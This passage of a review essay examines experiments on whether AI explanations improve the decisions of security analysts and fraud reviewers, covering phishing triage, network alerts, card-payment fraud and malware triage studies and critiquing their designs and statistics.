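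Smith and colleagues warn more generally that explanations can persuade users to accept both false alarms and missed threats. The spam experiment supports this warning only for missed threats. Rejection of false alarms depended instead on the model's accuracy, and people rejected more of them when the model was usually right. Stites and colleagues suggest that a reliable model may have helped people learn what ordinary email looked like.

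None of this shows what experienced analysts would do. They could normally open the email, follow up a doubtful detail and take longer than four seconds. They may also ignore explanations, as Sandia's analysts mostly did when the laboratory later added explanations to a working tool.

### Professional analysts with a verdict and a rationale

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested 167 professional security analysts. The agent, made by Bono's employer, Microsoft, reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious, decides whether each is malicious and writes a short rationale.

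Each analyst judged 25 such emails, using screenshots, lists of links and cleaned copies of any attachments. Their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy, and a correctly identified malicious email earned four times as many points as a correctly identified harmless one. Bono randomly assigned them to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
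- The "blind" group (59 people) saw the emails that the agent had judged malicious first, but did not know that an AI had sorted them.
- The "aware" group (56 people) saw emails in the same sorted order, with the agent's verdict and rationale. Bono also told them that about 80 per cent of its "malicious" verdicts and 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails from which Bono drew, so he planted some. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged. He gave each malicious email the rationale from a similar harmless one, so a fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, got the rationale for a genuine one. These mistakes were more realistic than Sandia's because the rationales fitted the wrong verdict.

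| Email | Correct decisions, control group | Correct decisions, aware group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, agent right | 65% | 86% |
| Malicious, agent wrong | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | 52% | 46% |

Only the two middle differences are statistically significant. Over a queue of 25 emails, these rates amount to about 21 correct decisions with the agent and 17 without it. Analysts caught about four of the five malicious emails in either case, so the whole improvement came from raising fewer false alarms. With the agent, they did slightly better on the attacks it recognised but lost that gain on the one it missed. Fewer false alarms save work, but a security manager who saw only the overall accuracy might assume that the agent had also helped analysts stop more attacks.

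The false all-clears harmed analysts' decisions the most. Analysts who saw one missed the attack 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for those working without AI.

We can't say how much of that 29-point difference came from the rationale. The aware group also saw the verdict and had heard that such verdicts were 95 per cent correct. They saw the false all-clear in a run of 20 emails that the agent had marked "not malicious", while the control group saw the emails in random order. Results from the blind group could have shown how much the order mattered, but Bono's published figures for the planted mistakes compare only the aware and control groups. The rationale was in a separate file alongside the other evidence, and the results don't distinguish analysts who opened it from those who didn't.

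Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny. They were about as likely to accept a false one as the control group was to make the same mistake unaided, and they spent 53 per cent more time than the control group on malicious emails. The comparison of error rates is fair but imprecise, because each person saw only one planted false alarm. The extra time is weaker evidence, because the aware group met most of its malicious emails at the start of the queue, when people are often slow because the task is new.

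#### Most of the productivity gain came from the queue

The paper's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It also assumes a different way of working, in which the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless and analysts review only the rest. If the agent misses a fifth of malicious emails, a fifth of its "malicious" verdicts are wrong and a fifth of all emails are malicious, the figure falls to 3.1.

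By comparing the aware and blind groups, Bono attributes 83 per cent of the gain in both scenarios to the shorter queue, and the other 17 per cent to knowing about the agent and seeing its verdicts and rationales. So the rationales can account for at most 17 per cent of the gain, and probably less.

Bono argues for letting the agent close the emails it clears, since analysts tend to agree with it about those. But when the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who reviewed it still caught the attack 54 per cent of the time, and nobody would catch it if the agent closed the email. Bono estimates that, with an agent that misses a fifth of malicious emails, this workflow would catch 70 per cent of them, compared with 79 per cent for analysts working alone. After he allowed for differences in experience, the gap shrank to four percentage points and was not statistically significant.

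### Changing the evidence on the screen

Singh and colleagues report a much larger improvement for ContextBuddy, the assistant that selects which context to show for an alert. In their user study, accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points and the time per alert fell by 24 per cent. The experiment didn't test explanations, so these gains aren't evidence that explanations help.

Thirteen people each classified 12 network alerts, four in each of three conditions. They sorted the alerts into six types, including harmless traffic, password guessing and hidden cryptocurrency mining. Ten of the participants knew something about computer networks, but only one had used an intrusion detection system.

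| | All features | Features chosen by ContextBuddy | Participant could change the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Reported use of explanations (maximum 5) | 4.06 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Trust in the AI and its explanations (maximum 7) | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

The fourth column of the published table, which has an accuracy of 75.0 per cent and no rating for explanations, reports ContextBuddy working alone, not a group of people working without explanations. The people in all three human conditions had SHAP explanations and said they used them to about the same extent. The experiment therefore compares showing people a selection of the evidence with showing them all of it.

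Even as a test of selection, the result is based on very few decisions. Thirteen participants each judged four alerts per condition, making 52 decisions. They got 34 right with all features and 45 right with ContextBuddy's selection. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one kind of alert, background traffic that the model had narrowly misclassified as password guessing. Each participant saw one example in each condition. Nobody classified it correctly with all features, and seven people did with the selection. Singh and colleagues used two such alerts for this comparison, so most of the improvement depends on them.

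ContextBuddy also used a different classifier for each selection of features, so the SHAP evidence could change with the selection. Participants may have done better because they had less to read, because the new evidence made the right answer clearer, or both.

Accuracy fell back to 65.4 per cent when participants could change the selection. In the discussion afterwards, they described this condition as having two versions of ContextBuddy. On the harder alerts the two sometimes disagreed, and participants did not know which to believe. But this condition always came last and used its own set of alerts, so tiredness or harder alerts could also explain the drop.

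People made far fewer mistakes with ContextBuddy's selection of features than with all the features, but their trust was slightly lower. The difference in trust may be due to chance. Still, a team that chose the screen with the higher trust score would have chosen the one on which people were less accurate.

### Comparing explanation formats

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with some security training each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

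The confidence display used bars and shading to show how sure the AI was. The written rationale went from an observation to a conclusion in two or three sentences. The counterfactual display stated what would have changed the recommendation, sometimes with sliders for trying other values. The hybrid display showed a confidence bar with a written rationale that participants could open beneath it.

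| Display | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | First judgement changed | Trust score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 12% | 54.2 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 18% | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 19% | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 23% | 77.9 |

Participants were significantly more accurate with the hybrid display than with the confidence display or the written rationale, but not significantly more accurate than with the counterfactual. They were accurate but slow with counterfactuals, which they found the most demanding. Written rationales compare better when speed counts as well as accuracy, because participants made about 2.6 correct decisions a minute with both written rationales and the hybrid display, compared with about 2.2 with counterfactuals and 2.1 with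 the confidence display.

These results can't establish whether explanations helped, because every participant had one. The confidence display comes closest to a recommendation without an explanation, but it still offered a simple counterfactual, since participants could hover over it to see how the AI's confidence would shift if the data changed.

The differences between formats are also hard to interpret. Each display's accuracy comes from 96 decisions, so the gap between the best and the worst is only 16 or 17 decisions. Rajhans rotated the order of the displays but does not report rotating the alerts between them. If the hybrid display was paired with easier alerts, it would look better than it was.

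The displays may also have given people different facts. According to one counterfactual, the alert would have had a lower priority if its source address had not been on a list of known threats, which tells the reader that the address is on the list. Unless the other displays included this fact, the counterfactual may have helped by providing evidence, and a plain note about the list might have worked just as well.

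That can't be the full explanation, because the hybrid display combined a confidence bar and a written rationale, which participants had already used separately. Participants were 11 points more accurate with the hybrid than with the rationale alone. Perhaps the confidence bar helps people decide when to examine a rationale more closely. But each person saw only four alerts, so differences between the alerts are at least as likely to explain the gap.

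Two of the measures have misleading names. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire and the paper never reports how often the AI was right. The paper calls the questionnaire the "Schaffer & Barlow Trust-in-Automation scale" but doesn't include it in the reference list, so readers can't look up the questions or check whether anyone has validated them. Rajhans also calls the 23 per cent of decisions that changed with the hybrid display "justified", although the paper's definition counts both right and wrong changes.

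Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically, while professionals preferred something more structured. This is plausible, but the paper gives no separate results for analysts and students, and Rajhans calls its recommendations preliminary because the sample was small. Rajhans is a software engineering manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security tools.

#### Does confident wording change what analysts accept?

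Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, examined the wording of an AI's advice. Participants, not all of them professional analysts, worked through a series of alerts in a simulated SOC with recommendations and brief explanations from an AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive than when it was tentative, and some mentioned the system's tone when justifying a decision. A run of high-confidence recommendations also made them quicker to accept the ones that followed.

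Early experience seemed to have a lasting effect. Some participants checked the AI less and less as the session went on. Others saw a misleading recommendation early, then kept checking and overriding the AI even when it was performing well.

These observations are reasonable, but the paper gives little evidence to judge them by. Its method and results sections don't give the number of participants, the size of the effect of wording or any statistical tests. Malamas and Koutras also contradict themselves by saying that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and the same behaviour from the AI, then comparing people who met an early error with people who didn't. Possibly everyone met the error and only some noticed it. If so, the people who kept checking may have been more careful from the start.

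The fixed order also makes the wording result hard to interpret. If everyone saw the same wording for each alert, the assertive recommendations may have been easier to accept because their alerts were clearer. Randomly varying the wording of the same recommendation would separate the effect of wording from that of alert clarity. Researchers would also need to report acceptance separately for right and wrong recommendations.

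### Which differences are likely to matter?

The evidence on format is inconsistent. At Sandia, participants did no better with graphs than with tables, or with seven features than with three. Rajhans found a 17-point difference between formats with about an eighth as many participants. Small experiments often exaggerate effects, which may fully explain the discrepancy. The results may also differ because the Sandia displays were all variations on one kind of feature list, while Rajhans's displays differed in what people could learn and do. ContextBuddy's best result also came from changing the evidence on the screen. Analysts could plausibly gain more from a relevant fact than from a better chart, but none of these experiments tested the two separately.

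The time people spent on each decision could also matter, because an explanation can't help much if they don't stop to read it. Sandia's participants took about four seconds per email, Rajhans's took about 20 seconds per alert, and ContextBuddy's took more than two minutes per decision. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways, but a SOC could test it by recording how long analysts keep an explanation open.

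The most useful evidence on whether to show explanations concerns threats that the AI wrongly labels harmless. Sandia's participants missed more spam when a mostly reliable model's mistakes came with explanations, and Microsoft's analysts missed more attacks when the AI gave a verdict and rationale that wrongly cleared them. Neither experiment found a clear increase in errors when the AI raised a false alarm. Only Sandia tested the explanation separately from the verdict, so the verdict alone could explain Microsoft's result. Still, the two results suggest that a SOC should be more careful about attaching persuasive reasons to "harmless" verdicts than to "malicious" ones.

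Bono's experiment could have largely answered whether explanations improve analysts' decisions if it had included a group who saw the agent's verdicts in the same order and heard the same accuracy figures, but received no rationales. Chowdhury and Tanvir have outlined a future study with human participants to test their method of showing confidence and uncertainty.

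## Do explanations help professional fraud analysts?

In two fraud-review experiments, professionals judged real cases with only an AI's score and similar cases with a score and an explanation, a comparison that the SOC experiments lack. In the better of the two, explanations made the analysts slower and more confident without measurably improving their decisions. The same three analysts took part in both experiments, so the evidence is fairly good for that team but weak for other analysts.

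### The first experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with an online retailer that uses a machine-learning model to score each card payment for fraud. The system approves payments scoring below 500 out of 1,000, about 82 per cent of the total, and declines the 3 per cent or so that score above 617. Analysts mostly review the payments in between, where the model is least certain and its score is least helpful.

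Three analysts judged 1,300 of these payments in stages. At first they saw only the payment data, such as the addresses, the type of browser and the customer's history. Next they saw the data and the model's score, and in the last stage they also saw an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a payment down the model's decision trees and credits each feature with the changes in score at its branches. All three kinds of explanation had the same format, a list of the six most influential features, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away.

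Jesus and colleagues chose the payments so that about half were fraudulent. In practice, 15 per cent of the payments that reach the analysts are fraudulent, so the last column below estimates accuracy at that rate, using the published error rates.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time | Estimated accuracy at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
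| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds | 77% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds | 72% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 seconds | 79% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 seconds | 80% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 seconds | 78% |

Analysts were most accurate with the data alone and barely better than chance with the score added. Explanations raised accuracy by between 6 and 9 percentage points, which made up most of the apparent loss, but these gains were not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had planned the explanation stage to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

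The harm from the score is doubtful too. Its p-value was 0.08, which is significant only because Jesus and colleagues set their threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. The published rates also imply that about 46 per cent of the payments in the data-only stage were fraudulent, compared with 53 per cent in the score stage. Analysts approved most payments, so the higher share of fraud would by itself have led to more mistakes. With the same share of fraud in both stages, the gap in error rates shrinks from 11 points to about 7.

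The artificial fraud rate affects the ranking even more. If analysts made the same kinds of error at the real fraud rate, all three explanations would rank slightly above the data alone, because analysts who saw explanations declined fewer honest customers. This reversal is also weak evidence, but it shows that the original ranking is of little use to a retailer.

The three methods also gave different reasons for the same scores. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared only about half of their listed features, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter. LIME listed the same feature for nearly 90 per cent of payments. The analysts liked LIME least, perhaps because a reason that applies to so many payments does little to explain any particular score.

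### A more realistic second experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, had the same three analysts judge new payments. This time 15 per cent of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real queue. Analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they would at work. Each of the seven arms had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300.

Two of the arms used placebo explanations. One placebo listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the internet address.

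#### Percent dollar regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost money, which they call percent dollar regret (PDR). It is the revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned:

PDR = [(β + δλ) × B + α × M] / [(1 + λ) × L]

B is the total value of the legitimate payments that the analyst blocked, M is the total value of the frauds that the analyst approved, and L is the total value of all the legitimate payments. The other terms describe what follows from a mistake:

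- β is the chance that a block loses the sale, since some customers simply pay another way.
- λ is the customer's expected future business, as a multiple of the current payment.
- δ is the chance that a block loses that future business.
- α is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of the payment. It covers the refund, the lost goods, card fees, and the risk of attracting more fraud or a penalty from the card companies.

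Suppose an analyst reviews eight legitimate payments of $100 each and two fraudulent ones of $50 and $1,000. For simplicity, let α = 1, β = 0.5 and λ = δ = 0. Perfect decisions would earn $800.

| | Accuracy | Revenue lost | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who blocks two legitimate payments and stops both frauds | 80% | 0.5 × $200 = $100 | 12.5% |
| Analyst who misses only the $1,000 fraud | 90% | 1 × $1,000 = $1,000 | 125% |

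The more accurate analyst loses ten times as much money as the less accurate one. PDR can exceed 100 per cent because a retailer can lose more to fraud than it earns from honest customers.

For the experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues set β at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and λ at 3, and counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times its value. (They write this as α = −3, treating it as negative revenue, although α must be positive in the formula.) Approving a fraud then costs 3.75 times as much as blocking a legitimate payment of the same size. They chose these values after the experiment, with the analysts' advice, which would be a concern if the results depended on them, but they report that their findings held when they varied the values.

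### Slower decisions and no clear improvement

| What analysts saw | PDR | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments flagged | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 seconds | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
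| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 seconds | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 seconds | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 seconds | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 seconds | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

None of the real explanations significantly changed regret, accuracy or the share of payments that analysts escalated. Analysts took 16 seconds longer per payment with TreeSHAP (the version of SHAP for tree-based models) than with the score alone (p = 0.01), and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). They took 6 seconds longer with LIME, but that difference may be due to chance.

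LIME had the highest accuracy but the worst regret. With LIME's explanations, analysts blocked about 17 fewer legitimate payments in 500 than with the score alone, but missed about eight more frauds. Accuracy rose because they made fewer errors overall. But at the costs above, if all the payments were the same size, the eight extra missed frauds would cost the retailer nearly twice as much as the 17 extra sales would bring in.

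Approving every payment would be correct 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any arm. But if fraudulent and legitimate payments were of similar size, approving everything would produce a regret of about 13 per cent, worse than in any arm, so the analysts did protect the retailer's money.

The time figures include a ten-minute penalty for each escalation. The score appeared to save analysts 28 seconds per payment, but about 22 of those seconds came from escalating fewer payments. Without the penalty, analysts spent about 38 seconds on a payment with the score alone, 42 to 49 with a real explanation, and 49 to 53 with a placebo. The extra time with placebos suggests that analysts looked at them.

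#### Analysts recognised the placebos

When analysts first saw the score, the share of decisions they said they were sure of rose from 12 to 24 per cent. With real explanations, that share was over 10 percentage points higher than with the score alone (p < 0.001). With either placebo, it fell back to about the same level as with the score alone. Analysts also rated the information on the placebo screens as worse than the data alone, even though those screens showed the same data plus a score.

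This differs from Eiband's food-app experiment, in which empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones. The fraud analysts could tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but their regret was about the same with both. A retailer that measured only its analysts' confidence would have concluded that the real explanations worked.

After the experiment, the analysts suggested two improvements. They wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, and a screen that used the explanation to point them to the relevant parts of the payment record. Both ideas would change the evidence or its layout, as ContextBuddy did for network alerts, and neither requires a better way of calculating feature scores.

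### How much weight can three analysts bear?

Neither experiment showed that explanations improved decisions. In the first, Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations gave no statistically significant gain in accuracy over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues say that the first experiment attributed a significant gain to explanations, and so they overstate the contrast when they describe their own conclusion as dramatically different. Their experiment gives better grounds for doubting that explanations help, because it was larger and closer to real work.

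The study's biggest weakness is that all three analysts went through the arms in the same order. They began with the data, then saw the score, and then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. They approved 72 per cent of payments in the first arm, 81 per cent in the second and about 86 per cent in the last two. They may have learned that fraud was fairly rare, or become more lenient.

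This drift could explain why, in the table, analysts caught 49 per cent of frauds with the score alone but between 30 and 41 per cent in every later arm. The Sandia explanations may have led people to accept spam, but the reasons in the real explanations here are unlikely to have caused the drop, because analysts caught no more frauds with the placebos. Each arm also contained only about 75 frauds, so the gap between the score alone and a real explanation was seven or eight payments.

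The slowdowns were nearly the same in a regression that controlled for differences between the analysts and in the value of payments, which makes it less likely that one unusually slow analyst produced them. The retailer had only three analysts available, and unlike in their normal work, they received no feedback on their decisions during the experiment. The payments date from 2019 and come from a single retailer.

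The experiment also does not rule out a useful benefit. A later analysis of the same data estimated regret at 6.8 to 11.2 per cent with the score alone and 7.8 to 11.6 per cent with TreeSHAP (90 per cent confidence intervals), so TreeSHAP might have cut regret by about two percentage points or raised it by about three. A two-point cut would save the retailer roughly a fifth of the money it loses to analysts' mistakes.

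### Can simulated users replace analysts?

In that later analysis, *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a simulation could have predicted the result cheaply. Their "simulated user" is a second machine-learning model that detects fraud from the information an analyst would see: the payment data, the score and an explanation. They trained it on 1,000 payments and then had it classify the 500 that the analysts had judged in the corresponding arm.

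| Information shown | PDR of the fraud model alone | PDR of the simulated user | PDR of the analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and score | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

After allowing for chance, Martin and colleagues found that the simulated users did about equally well with and without explanations. They take this match with the analysts' results as early evidence that simulations can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people. The evidence is weak because two small comparisons can both show no clear difference even if the simulated users don't behave like people. On individual payments, the simulated users predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud score did.

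A more basic problem is that a program processes all 112 features every time, so it doesn't need an explanation to point out the right ones. Researchers who rely on a simulation might therefore reject an explanation that would help a tired analyst.

More usefully, the simulation shows that in the original experiment the fraud model's own regret was much higher on the payments in the LIME arm than on the others. This suggests that those payments were harder or that mistakes on them cost more, so LIME's poor result may be partly due to which payments happened to be in its arm.

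The analysts also missed signs of fraud that were on their screens. Across the three explanation arms, they approved 145 payments that the simulated user would have flagged, and 54 of those were fraudulent. They also declined 119 payments that the simulated user would have approved, and only 13 of those were fraudulent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the analysts, since the simulated user had learned from the correct answers to 1,000 similar payments. Still, a better tool could have improved the analysts' decisions in ways that the explanations did not.

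Martin and colleagues then hid the payment data and gave the simulated user only the score and the six highlighted features. Its regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2 per cent), but rose slightly with TreeSHAP (to 9.7 per cent) and more with LIME (to 15.2 per cent). They suggest that analysts might save time by reviewing such a summary instead of the full record. This needs to be tested with real analysts. In interviews, analysts said that many features matter about equally when a payment is legitimate, so showing only six of the 112 features could make it harder to clear an honest customer.

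### Fraud and money-laundering studies from 2026

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a similar result from a larger experiment. The researchers collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, and compared having no explanation with eight versions of SHAP. Each version replaces the features that SHAP treats as unknown with different values, such as zero, an average or values from similar cases.

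No version of the explanations significantly improved accuracy. Three of them clearly raised confidence, and with the strongest, the odds that a participant reported higher confidence were 58 per cent greater than without an explanation. One version had almost no effect on confidence, although the paper's summary says that explanations raised it "consistently". Common technical tests of explanation quality, such as whether removing the highlighted features changes the model's output, didn't predict which explanations people would find clear.

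These results are less precise than the number of reviews suggests. If participants would have been right 80 per cent of the time without the version that raised confidence most, their accuracy with it could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 85 per cent. The analysis also combines professionals with other participants, and fraud review with tasks such as judging credit and maternal health risks, so it supports the earlier finding but does not settle it for fraud analysts.

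Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may encourage automation bias. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about that, but to demonstrate it, researchers would have to show that people accepted more of the model's wrong outputs. The study is also not fully independent of the other three, because researchers at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, took part in all four. The findings are unfavorable to explanations, a common feature of such software, so commercial bias is less likely to account for them.

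Other recent work reports more favorable results, but from weaker tests. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals preferred explanations that traced a path through suspicious cryptocurrency transactions over those that listed features, and rated them higher for qualities such as clarity and usefulness. The fraud analysts in the second experiment also preferred real explanations to placebos, but the real explanations made no difference to how well they decided.

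The most impressive figures come from OCBC, a bank in Singapore that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that scores customers with a machine-learning model, calculates SHAP values and uses a language model to turn them into a short narrative. Three analysts used the system for a month and confirmed 89 per cent of its alerts as mules, compared with 61 per cent under the bank's old rules. Alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month, so the monthly number of confirmed mules rose from roughly 130 to 270.

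The narratives may not have contributed to that improvement. OCBC replaced its rules with a much better detector at the same time, and in tests on earlier cases about 91 per cent of the customers the new detector flagged were mules. An 89 per cent confirmation rate is therefore about what we would expect from the detector alone. Analysts did say that an earlier version with SHAP charts was slow to interpret and that the narratives made triage easier, so the change may well have saved them effort. But the analysts who confirmed the alerts could see the narratives, and a narrative that wrongly persuaded an analyst would also have raised the confirmation rate.

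## Do analysts use explanations in daily security work?

Participants in the controlled studies had little to look at besides the explanation, whereas analysts at work have many other sources and choose which to open. Few studies record those choices, but the available evidence suggests that analysts seldom open an explanation of a model's score, though they readily use evidence about the case itself.

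### A TreeSHAP display in a live malware tool

After its experiment with spam emails, Sandia tried explanations with a working incident-response team. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The team's 11 analysts handled alerts about suspicious files, such as PDFs and documents containing macros (small embedded programs). A classifier labelled each file malicious, benign or uncertain. Analysts promoted an alert to an "event" if it seemed to need deeper investigation.

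Analysts could already open an explanation of the classifier's output, but it was poorly organised. The new display used TreeSHAP to rank the ten most influential features, with red bars for those that pointed towards malware and green bars for those that pointed away. The trial therefore compared a new explanation with an older one and included no period without explanations.

The researchers added code that recorded clicks and mouse movements, and took the rest of their data from records that the team's software already kept. They collected data for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 of them to events.

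| | Before the new display | After the new display |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 9 | 8 |
| Events in which somebody opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Analyst agreed with the classifier, where it gave a definite verdict | 9 of 9 | 6 of 7 |
| Average time an event stayed open, if somebody opened the explanation | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |

The new display clearly did not become a routine part of investigating events, but the trial included too few events to conclude much more. If analysts opened the explanation in two of eight events, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 65 per cent. At the pace of this trial, collecting 100 events for each version of the display would take about two and a half years.

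The published results also include no figures for how often analysts opened explanations for the 2,817 alerts they did not promote. These were most of the team's triage decisions and would include any alerts that analysts wrongly dismissed.

#### No test of reading the explanation

The trial gives almost no support for the claim in the paper's abstract that explanations did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions. The logs record whether analysts agreed with the classifier, and the paper never compares their decisions with the truth. Even the data on agreement are of little use, because analysts opened an explanation in only four events. The analyst agreed with the classifier in three of them, and in the fourth the classifier was uncertain. An explanation that greatly helped everyone who read it could have produced the same results.

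The times are no more informative. The average rose from 85 to 724 minutes because one event stayed open for about 23 hours, and an event can stay open overnight while nobody works on it.

The researchers also sent the 11 analysts a 16-question survey about trust and satisfaction, and only one replied. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the trial, states in its abstract that the tools increased trust. One reply can't support that claim, and the later abstract omits it.

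### Why analysts left the explanation closed

Analysts saw the classifier's verdict in their incident-tracking system, where they also recorded their conclusions, but they had to switch to a separate file-scanning program and expand a menu to see the explanation. The researchers expected this to discourage people, so they held a day of training. Some analysts missed the training and gave that as their reason for not using the explanation display.

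The separate program can't have been the whole problem. According to the logs, there was one event after the change in which nobody opened the scanning program, which implies that somebody opened it in the other seven. In five of those seven, no analyst expanded the menu to see the explanation.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues argue that other evidence was quicker to use than the explanations. Analysts could examine the suspicious file itself, or use summaries that developers had designed around their feedback. Automatic tools had already dealt with the obvious malware, so several good detectors often gave conflicting results on the remaining files. Explaining one detector's result would not necessarily resolve the conflict.

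The explanation was also hard to check. One feature had a name like "pdf text keyword view", which could mean several things to someone who had not built the model. The display did not link features to the parts of the PDF that had triggered them, so an analyst who wanted to verify a feature still had to search the file.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues think analysts ignored the explanation mainly because checking the model was not part of their job. Analysts had to decide whether a file was dangerous, and their normal procedure did not include evaluating a detector's reasoning. The researchers had assumed that understanding the model's reasons would help with triage, which they now call a false premise. They add that ignoring the explanation may have helped, because following the same steps for every file, whichever detector raised the alert, could make decisions more consistent.

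The researchers found that lack of time, though a more obvious reason, was less important in this team. The alert volume supports this finding. The classifier triggered about 36 alerts a day, so even if analysts had spent an extra 16 seconds on each, as the fraud analysts did with TreeSHAP, the whole team would have lost less than ten minutes a day.

Analysts themselves mentioned the missed training, but the paper does not explain how the researchers established the other reasons. The researchers also suggest that analysts trusted the classifier too much to question it, because analysts agreed with it in 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite verdict. But analysts could also have agreed after checking the facts themselves, which seems more likely because staff viewed each of the 17 events between 10 and 85 times. In the one event where an analyst disagreed with the classifier, nobody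 opened the explanation.

### The people who maintain the model

Nyre-Yu and colleagues then interviewed three people who helped maintain the models, and these maintainers were more interested in the explanations. The main maintainer retrained the models every week or month, which meant finding misclassified files, working out what they really were and deciding whether to add them to the training data. Knowing which features caused a misclassification is useful for this work because it may show that the model needs a new feature or more examples of a certain kind.

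All three said that the display should show the model's confidence, because they thought it would be difficult to judge the output critically without it. A list of ten features can be misleading when the model uses hundreds. Suppose the ten on display add 2.0 points towards "malicious" and the rest together add 1.9 points towards "benign". The chart would look like strong evidence of malware, although the model was almost undecided.

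They also asked for definitions of the features, the total weight on each side, similar past files and the exact content that triggered each feature. The last two would help analysts as well, because they concern the file more than the model.

We don't know whether the maintainers would have used an improved display, because the researchers asked three people in one organisation for their opinions and did not log what they did afterwards. The interviews did reveal a possible problem with how the team trained its models. The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, but the analysts usually agreed with the model. If analysts sometimes accept a wrong verdict and maintainers treat it as correct, retraining could reinforce the model's mistake.

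### When two explanations contradict each other

Explanations also caused difficulties for people who did look at them. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to build explanations into a tool at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. The tool's model estimates whether Python files contain machine learning, so that analysts can find code that may need extra testing. Suh and colleagues used SHAP and LIME to highlight the words in each file that counted for or against the model's answer.

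They included both methods partly in the hope that the two together would be more dependable. But SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong support for the model's answer while LIME marked the same word as strong evidence against it. This confused users, and Suh and colleagues suspect that such conflicts could make people distrust the model. That distrust may be unwarranted, because two methods can disagree about the reasons for a correct answer. The methods had also disagreed in the first fraud experiment, but analysts couldn't notice because each saw only one explanation per payment.

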